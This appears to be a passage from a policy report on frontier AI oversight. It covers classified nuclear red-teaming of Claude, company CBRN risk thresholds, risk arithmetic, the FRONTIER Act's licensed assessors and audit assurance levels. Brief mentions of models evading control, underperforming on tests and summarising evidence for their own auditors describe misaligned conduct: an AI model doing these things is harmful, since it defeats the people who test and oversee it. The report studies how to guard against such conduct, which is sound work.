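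In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article, based on unclassified sources, about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such restrictions on private work.

A company faces this problem at every stage of a test. A realistic question might contain Restricted Data, and so might a model's correct answer, even if the model was trained only on public text. To grade the answer, the company needs someone who knows whether it is right, but the people most likely to know have security clearances and may not be free to say, since confirming a correct guess can itself reveal a secret. Publishing the test would add to the risk. Prosecutors might well leave a careful company alone, but its lawyers would still have good reason to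 advise against testing.

OpenAI tested the nuclear and radiological knowledge of the model behind its deep research tool using only unclassified information. In its February 2025 safety report on the tool, the company acknowledged that it could not verify the critical steps in developing a weapon without access to Restricted Data. A good score on such a test might reflect only knowledge of published physics.

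Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources widely, so the material is easier to get than plutonium, though it still requires a license. Much of the relevant knowledge also falls outside Restricted Data, so a company could probably do more of the testing itself than it could for nuclear weapons, with government advice on what to leave out. Laws and company documents usually group nuclear and radiological weapons together, which obscures this difference.

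### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has the knowledge and clearances that companies lack. It began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, although it planned to share them with scientific laboratories.

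Anthropic announced in August 2025 that, after a year of testing, the two organizations had built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and harmless ones (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)). NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated artificial conversations to test it, which avoided giving the government real users' data. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

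In this test, Anthropic reported, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures reveal the mix of prompts. If *h* is the harmful share, then

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

which gives *h* ≈ 0.73. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, so roughly 80 were harmless. Getting all 80 right is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

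Even a much lower false-alarm rate matters, because real misuse is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 nuclear conversations is a genuine attempt at misuse and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 10,000 conversations, it would probably catch the one real attempt but also raise about 100 false alarms, which someone or something would have to sort through. When Anthropic used the classifier on a share of real traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. Another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

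This is good evidence that a government agency can turn secret knowledge into a tool that a company can use openly. Anthropic offered to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. But the classifier only detects what users ask about. The NNSA red-teaming examined how much the model could help them, and its results are not public.

The arrangement was also voluntary, and an unrelated dispute put it at risk. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and on February 27, 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026)). Agencies had six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson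 as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. Testing a model on government computers is a use of it, so the order threatened the testing too. Relations had improved enough by September for Anthropic's chief executive to sign the White House accord, but a law would give the testing a firmer basis.

There is little public evidence of similar nuclear testing in 2026. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models for national security risks before release. That November, it set up a task force with the Energy Department and its national laboratories, covering nuclear and radiological security among other areas. More may be happening in private, as Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* in August 2026 that the administration was developing secret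 safety measures with the companies.

In the UK, the equivalent expertise is at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains the country's warheads. AISI has published results on chemistry and biology, but a serious nuclear test would need the Establishment's staff and secure computers, and a developer willing to hand over its model. A 1958 defense agreement lets the American and British governments exchange nuclear weapons information, so one classified test could in principle serve both countries.

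### How company frameworks treat each danger

Anthropic's policy used to have thresholds for all four CBRN dangers. In March 2025 the company added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, which is probably the most relevant threat for nuclear weapons. The version that took effect in February 2026 replaced these thresholds, and the July 2026 version has weapons thresholds only for chemistry and biology. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing level of protection at those thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The policy's threshold for automated research also mentions "weapons development" as a field where such research could be dangerous, but Anthropic's evaluations for that threshold currently cover only AI research.

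OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked all four dangers together. The April 2025 version tracks biology and chemistry but makes nuclear and radiological risk a "research category", which has no threshold for action. The table compares these policies with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. It gives dates because companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

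| Company and version | Chemical | Nuclear and radiological |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Joint thresholds with biology | No threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tracked jointly with biology | Research category, no threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Part of a single CBRN threshold | Part of the same threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | Joint thresholds with biology | No threshold |
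| xAI, August 2025 | General rule on weapons of mass destruction, with some chemistry questions | Same general rule, no nuclear question set |

Google DeepMind's written approach is the most complete, though a single threshold for four dangers doesn't guarantee equally good tests of each. If a company leaves a danger out, little else in these documents would lead it to look for that danger. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside their predefined categories.

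Companies have defensible reasons for giving nuclear risk less attention than biological risk. Nuclear material is scarce, which makes the risk less urgent, and companies can't test for it properly by themselves. Some laws still cover it. California's SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic addresses such legal definitions in a separate compliance document, so its best-known safety policy no longer covers everything the company has to assess.

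Public evidence varies much more across biological, chemical and nuclear weapons than policy does. Biology has question sets, planning trials and a large laboratory trial. Chemistry has scattered expert ratings, such as those from September. For nuclear weapons, the most detailed public result is one classifier's performance on a few hundred artificial prompts. New work also tends to focus on biology. MCNAIR, the group that reviewed Anthropic's September findings, identified a May 2026 RNA sequence design task as the company's newest automated test for novel weapons. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) covers misuse attempts that Anthropic said it had blocked, and the weapons-related work it describes was also biological.

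### One duty or separate tests

The simplest law would require a test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and leave the details to a regulator. Romney's 2024 U.S. Senate bill did roughly this. It proposed a Commerce Department office that would have designed one evaluation for CBRN and cyber risks, in coordination with NNSA and other agencies. Each developer would have run the evaluation before release and sent in the results. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model and blocked its release if the safeguards were insufficient.

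The bill was right to have the government design the test, but it had the company run it. If the nuclear part contained Restricted Data, the company could not run it on ordinary computers with uncleared staff. If the government removed everything secret, the test would have much the same weakness as OpenAI's unclassified one. The bill also required the office to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, but did not mention chemistry.

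Another weakness of a single duty is that a company can meet it with strong evidence on biology and almost nothing on the other dangers, as the Opus 5 report illustrates. But a single duty also keeps every danger covered when a company rewrites its framework. A law could keep this advantage by requiring a separate finding for each of the four dangers, while assigning the tests to whoever can run them.

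| Danger | Who could run the test | What the law would need to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | The developer | Minimum standards for methods and reporting |
| Chemical | The developer, with government advice | Separate chemical results, including on access to precursors |
| Radiological | The developer for unclassified questions, the government for the rest | A rule on which questions are safe to use |
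| Nuclear | The government, in a classified facility | A duty on the developer to supply the model and on the government to test it |

The law would need to include both duties in the last row. A developer can be at fault for refusing to provide the model, including a version without safeguards, but not for failing to run a test that the law forbids it to run. The agency would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if it misses that deadline. The Senate bill's 90 days is too long to fit between Anthropic's recent releases, but fully testing every release for nuclear weapons misuse is probably unnecessary. A fixed schedule would be enough, as with laboratory trials in biology.

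Secrecy would still make the results hard to trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith", and accepting a classified pass would require that faith. The government could reduce the problem by publishing the test date, the model version, whether the safeguards were on, and a short unclassified conclusion. Members of Congress with access to classified material could review the rest. Neither step would give an enemy useful information about a weapon, and the public would learn more than Anthropic or NNSA has disclosed about the results of their red-teaming since 2024.

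## Turning a test result into a legal line

A test produces a score, a success rate or an expert's rating, and lawmakers must decide which results oblige a developer to act. A capability threshold might be a doubling of the rate at which novices complete a virology procedure, while a risk threshold might be one extra death per million people a year. A model can cross one threshold without crossing the other, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get it, and how well society can defend itself.

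Older industries often use risk thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those thresholds, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

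AI has almost no operating record to check risk estimates against, unlike aircraft and nuclear reactors, which have long ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and relying on the capability thresholds for decisions about models.

### Deriving one threshold from the other

The basic calculation is short:

added events = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

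Suppose ten groups attempt an attack over a decade, and the model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 2.5%. The model then adds 10 × 0.015 = 0.15 expected successful attacks. If each successful attack would kill 1,000 people, that is 150 expected deaths over the decade. Anterola and colleagues also base their proposals on the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success.

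Running the calculation backward gives a capability threshold. If a legislature would accept at most 0.05 added events a decade, then with ten attempts a decade the success rate could rise by at most half a percentage point, from 1% to 1.5%, which is a 1.5-fold increase. The model in the example exceeds this threshold, so its developer would need safeguards that remove at least two-thirds of the added risk.

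The trouble is that every input is a guess.

| Change to the example | Added events per decade |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.15 |
| 2 attempts | 0.03 |
| 50 attempts | 0.75 |
| Success rate of 0.2% without the model, still rising 2.5-fold | 0.03 |
| Success rate of 5% without the model, still rising 2.5-fold | 0.75 |
| Success rises only 1.4-fold, from 1% | 0.04 |
| The model also doubles the number of attempts, to 20 | 0.40 |

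The low guesses for the number of attempts and the starting success rate give a result of 0.006. The high guesses give 3.75, which is 625 times as much. The legislature's limit of 0.05 lies between these results, so two honest analysts could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Better testing would only partly narrow this range, because an uplift trial can't measure how many people will attempt an attack.

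The success rate combines several stages. Five stages with a 40% chance each give an overall chance of about 1%. If a model made one of those stages certain, the overall rate would rise to about 2.6%, which is the most that help with that stage alone could achieve. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages in this way. They find that AI helps most with information and planning, where models already score as high as some tests can measure. Obtaining materials, formulation and delivery are still mostly physical or hands-on problems. They don't find this very reassuring, because an attacker may have several routes through a stage and laboratory automation is making the physical stages easier.

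Koessler and colleagues see advantages in doing the calculation anyway. It expresses different dangers in the same units, so that a company doesn't accept far more risk from one than from another. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the result, that the risk is acceptable. But the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each stage, which would make it harder for any one person to skew the total. The knowledge needed for the estimate is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have the intelligence on would-be attackers.

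The scope of a risk threshold matters as much as its level. US rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later merged them into a single limit of 100 in a million. A law that set a separate limit for each of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would accept four times as much total risk as a law that applied the same limit to all four combined. The time period matters too, because a 12-month limit, though convenient for business planning, would miss a biological weapons project that takes several years.

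Lawmakers can't simply copy another industry's risk limit, because the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. If a statute contained a figure like 0.05 events a decade, every enforcement case would become an argument about inputs that nobody can observe. It would be better to publish the calculation as the reasoning behind a capability threshold, so that others can challenge the guesses in it.

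### How company thresholds differ

Anterola and colleagues compared the wording that the three leading developers use. For known biological weapons it looks similar.

| Company and version | Whom the model would have to help | Stated comparison | Company's finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None in the threshold | Treated as crossed since Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
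| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | Treated as crossed since 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | None in the threshold | Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it, November 2025 |

None of these thresholds contains a number. Anthropic requires "significant" help and OpenAI "meaningful" help, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on added harm "at severe scale", which also requires a judgment about outcomes. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem across twelve companies, whose thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Even the best current practice on thresholds would be a weak model for a law, since a company that copied the best of its peers would score 75% on their criteria for governance but only 39% on those for analyzing and evaluating risk.

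The wording for novel weapons is worse. Google DeepMind has no equivalent threshold, and OpenAI's published evaluations don't show how it would test for its own. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that its threshold, taken "at face value", would already cover Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It called this a very literal reading that missed the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. A company can revise its own policy, but a court enforcing the threshold would start with the literal reading.

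Cyberattack capability is the clearest case of developers treating similar models differently. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber capability "High" under its framework, which led to extra safeguards and a program to control access. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so its thresholds did not require whatever precautions it took with Mythos Preview. An earlier version of its policy had put off defining a cyber threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

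Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that companies could exceed. For cyberattacks, a model would reach the lowest threshold if it fully completed that simulated attack even once with a budget of 100 million tokens. No model had done this before 2026. A yes-or-no result also leaves less room for dispute than a score.

The result still depends on the number of attempts. The proposal's rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval it uses, a single success is always enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty, so a company that could choose would run ten. The proposal sensibly has testers set the number beforehand, and in a law the regulator should set it.

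For biology they propose no threshold yet, because no current test is hard enough for the best models, validated by outsiders and broad enough to cover the whole process. They do describe a possible one. Experts would estimate a model's effect at each stage, and the model would cross the threshold if simulations based on those estimates gave at least a 10% chance of, for example, a doubling in overall success. The gains would have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back.

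Their third proposal covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it sped up progress to at least five times the trend for three months. That would add 12 months of progress, the same as Anthropic's own standard of double speed for a year. Mythos Preview's result was 2.7 times the trend. But a company that ran at three times the trend for a year would gain two extra years of progress without crossing the threshold. A limit on the total gain would cover that case.

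### Three ways to write the line into law

**The developer sets the threshold.** California takes this approach in SB 53, and New York's law is similar. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. This approach is the fastest to update, since a company can rewrite its framework in a day, but it is also the easiest to exploit. A precise threshold is easier to break than a vague one, so fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague thresholds.

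**Statutes set a broad standard.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill of July 2026, uses the same figures and requires the harm to come from a single incident. A model can meet the definition by providing "assistance that is not publicly available" for a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The other ways to meet it involve a model that acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control.

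These figures cover only the severity of the harm. The risk also has to be "foreseeable and material", and the bill attaches no probability to those words. Nobody could tell from the text whether 0.15 or 0.006 added events a decade is material. The figures also fit poorly with the companies' own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues point out that their biological scenarios, like the companies' wording, concern mass-casualty attacks, so a model could stay under such a threshold and still help with an attack that kills 60 people.

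The bill adds a second standard for the largest developers. Their safeguards must be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this is the benchmark for their outside assessors. The standard is weak because a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if a $10 million safeguard could remove most of the harm. The UK's nuclear rules would require that safeguard. They also set an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of the benefits, which the bill lacks. The benefits are also hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues note that maritime regulators have used company revenue as a guide, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

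The July text also keeps much of the first approach. A large developer would choose its own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue within 180 days and review every year. Those requirements would have to address thresholds, so the Under Secretary could arguably use them to set a common minimum. But Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow", and a company that disliked a numerical threshold would probably argue the same in court.

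Changing the statute itself would be slow. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* rightly described seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill as fast for Congress. But the bill had not become law by early December, and in the meantime Anthropic had released two more versions of its leading public model.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the government would set specific standards and CAISI would enforce them. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and others called for something similar, urging the Senate to let government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (ARI, 2026). All developers would then face the same pass mark and know it in advance.

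A government standard can still go out of date. For example, a limit set at the expert score on the Virology Capabilities Test would now cover every leading model. For any official benchmark, the regulator would need to keep the questions secret, replace them regularly and employ staff who can tell when a model is performing below its ability. The thresholds belong in regulations, which an agency can change in months. The statute can set what should last longer, including how severe a harm must be to count and who has to prove what.

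Not every federal proposal moves in this direction. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

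### What to compare the model with

All of these approaches need a baseline. Under the FRONTIER Act, information doesn't count toward catastrophic risk if people can get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's chatbot also provides it.

But that qualification applies only to information. The main definition refers to "assistance" that is not publicly available, without mentioning foundation models. If a free rival model can troubleshoot a failed experiment, a developer could argue that such assistance is now public. The two provisions together suggest the drafters didn't intend this, and a few extra words would settle the question.

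There is a reasonable case for considering rivals' models when judging a new model's risk, because holding back the new model prevents little harm if anyone can download an equally capable one. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company allows for what it expects its competitors to release, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors.

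A law could define the threshold by comparison with tools that don't use AI, so that a rival's release never moves it. It could still let the regulator consider rivals' models when choosing a response. A long delay may be pointless if an equivalent model is freely available, but safeguards and security would usually still be worthwhile because the rival may later withdraw its model or improve its protections.

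The comparison should also be in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the earlier table, a 2.5-fold increase adds 25 times as many events when the starting rate is 5% as when it is 0.2%. A law can use "twice as likely" as a threshold only if it specifies the task and the starting rate is known.

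### When a test can't rule danger out

Suppose the legal limit is a twofold increase in success. The Active Site laboratory trial estimated that AI changed novices' success by a factor of between 0.74 and 2.62. The true figure could easily be below two, but it could also be above two. Whichever side had the burden of proof would therefore lose, whether that was the government trying to prove that the model was over the limit or the developer trying to prove that it was under.

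Companies have so far tended to put the burden of proof on themselves. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its biological threshold but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Its policy calls for "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in likelihood" of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. This caution is admirable but voluntary, and a company under commercial pressure could decide that a weaker argument was compelling enough.

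The FRONTIER Act would put the burden of proof on the government when a developer requests a hearing on an emergency order against its model. The Secretary of Commerce, who would issue the order, would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were also debating a rule that would put the burden on developers, by letting the Secretary request proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

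The right burden depends on what happens next. A response is worth its cost if

probability that the model is dangerous > cost of the response ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $2 billion in expected harm, and either better safeguards or a long delay would prevent all of it. If the safeguards cost $50 million, they are worthwhile when there is at least a 2.5% chance that the model is dangerous. If the delay costs $1 billion, the chance has to be at least 50%. These figures are illustrative, but the difference between the two thresholds is typical. False alarms that are tolerable when the response is cheap become a serious objection when it is expensive.

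The standard of proof should therefore depend on what the test result triggers. To avoid safeguard and security requirements, the developer should have to show that a model is below the threshold, and an inconclusive test should count as crossing it. The government should have to show that danger is likely before it imposes a long delay or a ban.

### When companies change their own thresholds

A threshold set in advance does little good if a company can move it after seeing the results. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days after the change. It could therefore raise a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. The minimum requirements would limit how far it could raise the threshold, but only if they covered that threshold.

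ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a ratchet for the government's own standards, which could "never fall below a level already set". This would stop a later administration from quietly weakening them, but it would also preserve mistakes. A strict ratchet would also forbid raising a capability threshold even if better screening of DNA orders closed off a route to a weapon and made the higher threshold safe.

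Delaying the effect of a change seems better. A developer could tighten a threshold at once, but it would have to publish any loosening, say, 60 days before using it. The regulator could object during that time, and the old threshold would still apply to every model whose testing had already begun. Developers could still make honest corrections, including the one Anthropic wants to make to its wording on novel weapons, but they would have to explain them before they affected a release.

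### What has to follow a crossing

Stelling and colleagues graded companies partly on whether they specify the level of protection required at each level of danger. They found that companies tend to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's framework to describe how the company uses test results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. But it similarly wouldn't tie any particular result to a required action.

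The law should first require safeguards against misuse and specify how well they must work. In the earlier example, they have to remove two-thirds of the added risk. If they remove only a tenth, 0.135 of the original 0.15 added events remain. The requirement may be far stricter for cyberattacks. Under Anterola and colleagues' rough assumptions, a model like Mythos Preview would stay below $1 billion of added harm a year only if safeguards cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have through an ordinary public service. They present the figure as a target for auditors to check. The exact number deserves little weight, but it shows why simply having a filter shouldn't be enough to comply with the law.

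Security against theft has to come earlier. Someone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, and the model may be worth stealing months before its release. The duty to protect it should therefore start when a test first shows that it has crossed the line, even if the company never plans to sell it. Publishing the parameters also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall them. A developer that wants to publish them should have to show that the model is acceptable without safeguards.

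Delay makes sense when the safeguards aren't ready or fail their own tests. It should end when they pass, so the developer has a reason to fix them quickly. Koessler and colleagues suggest intermediate steps, such as telling the board or the regulator, or running further tests with outsiders.

The least burdensome response to a test result over a threshold is to notify the government, but the July FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly require this. The bill would have developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but its list of incidents covers events such as stolen parameters, actual harm and loss of control, and doesn't include test results over a threshold. The government might learn of such a result from the report that accompanies a public release. For a model in internal use, it might have to wait for a summary due only every three months. Adding threshold crossings to the 72-hour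 list would fix this and let the government begin any classified testing of its own while the developer was still working on safeguards.

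## Who does the checking

For each threshold, someone has to run the tests and someone has to decide whether the results are believable. At present the developer usually does both. A law could leave that arrangement in place and only require the developer to publish the results. It could also require the developer to hire an auditor or use a government-licensed assessor, or it could have government staff test the model.

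| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Who sees the findings | After a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company tests itself | The company | Complete | The company, and the public as far as the company publishes | The company decides |
| The company hires an auditor | The company | Set by contract, or by statute | The company and its board, and often the public in redacted form | Pressure from the board and the public |
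| A licensed assessor (FRONTIER Act) | The company | Unredacted records, staff and systems, by law | The government and the company at once, then the public in redacted form | Deadlines for a response, and an emergency referral in the worst cases |
| Government staff | Taxpayers, unless the law charges fees | By agreement so far | The government and the company, and the public as far as the government allows | Depends on whether the law lets the government block a release |

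A company that tests itself has the best access and the shortest delays, but outsiders may never notice its mistakes. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly based on a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

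A hired auditor can catch such errors, on terms the company negotiates. The White House accord uses this arrangement, and its signatories have until December 31 to hire an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### The licensed assessor in the FRONTIER Act

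The July text of the House of Representatives bill would take some of that control away from the largest companies. A "very large" developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed outside assessor.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. IVOs would also have to report where their money comes from and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

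The developer then has a year to choose an IVO, starting from the day the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the July text became law on February 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of July. If the first license took another three months, developers would have until late October 2028 to retain an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about ten new versions of its leading model in that time.

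The IVO can ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and its work covers models the company uses only internally. The company can impose security and confidentiality rules if it tailors them narrowly. If the company materially limits access, the IVO must disclose this in its report.

The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. Each report starts a series of deadlines.

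| Latest day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

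If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model.

Except in an emergency, a bad report has light consequences for the company. The penalties in this part of the bill cover failures such as refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the response, and none applies simply because the company's IVO considers its safeguards inadequate. The Under Secretary's rules must specify when corrective action is mandatory, so the regulator could close this gap, but a company would have less room to challenge the duty if Congress wrote it into the statute.

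The IVO has more to lose. The Under Secretary must revoke its license if it departs materially from its plan, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. It also loses the license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This provision is clever because an IVO that stays silent to please a client risks its whole business. It may also lead IVOs to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations.

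Lawsuits would add little to that pressure. The bill protects IVOs from claims over catastrophic harm unless a victim can prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, since a single claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit and few organizations would do the work unprotected. But under the bill, people injured after a merely careless assessment could recover nothing from the assessor.

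### Lighter audits and embedded officials

The same bill requires all large developers, including the very large ones, to have a lighter audit every year. The auditor needs relevant experience but no license. The audit checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The company can forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing documents.

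The lighter audit is stricter about conflicts of interest. The bill bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. For IVOs, the text leaves these matters to the regulations.

It is unclear how much of this audit the government would see. One clause gives officials a redacted copy of the audit report, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

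Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. If the FRONTIER Act passed in February 2027, its compliance audits would be due at about the same time, more than a year before an IVO had to report.

The SAFE AI Act draft would embed government evaluators in the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar in September 2026, but with outside evaluators such as METR instead of officials. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a fair objection to the voluntary version, but under a statute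 like SAFE, the company could not remove the evaluators after a finding it disliked.

A government body that tests models may still lack the power to stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's in June, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

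### How much an audit can establish

Two audits can reach the same conclusion and deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, which they considered the peak of practice in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. The top two levels leave progressively less to trust, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. (Several of its contributors work for groups that evaluate AI models, including METR and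 Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing as well as experience of it.)

For a biological weapons test, an AAL-1 auditor might read the results and rerun some questions. An AAL-2 auditor would probably also ask which other versions the company tested, whether it left out any runs, and who decided the score was acceptable. Depending on the level, auditors may need access to the model's internal workings, training processes, allocation of computing power, governance records and staff.

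Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize material that the company cannot share directly. That could work well for routine records, but if the company's own model writes the summary, the auditor has to trust the system it is auditing.

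Audit findings also go out of date. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions change. The FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports partly serve this purpose, though they depend on the IVO noticing the change.

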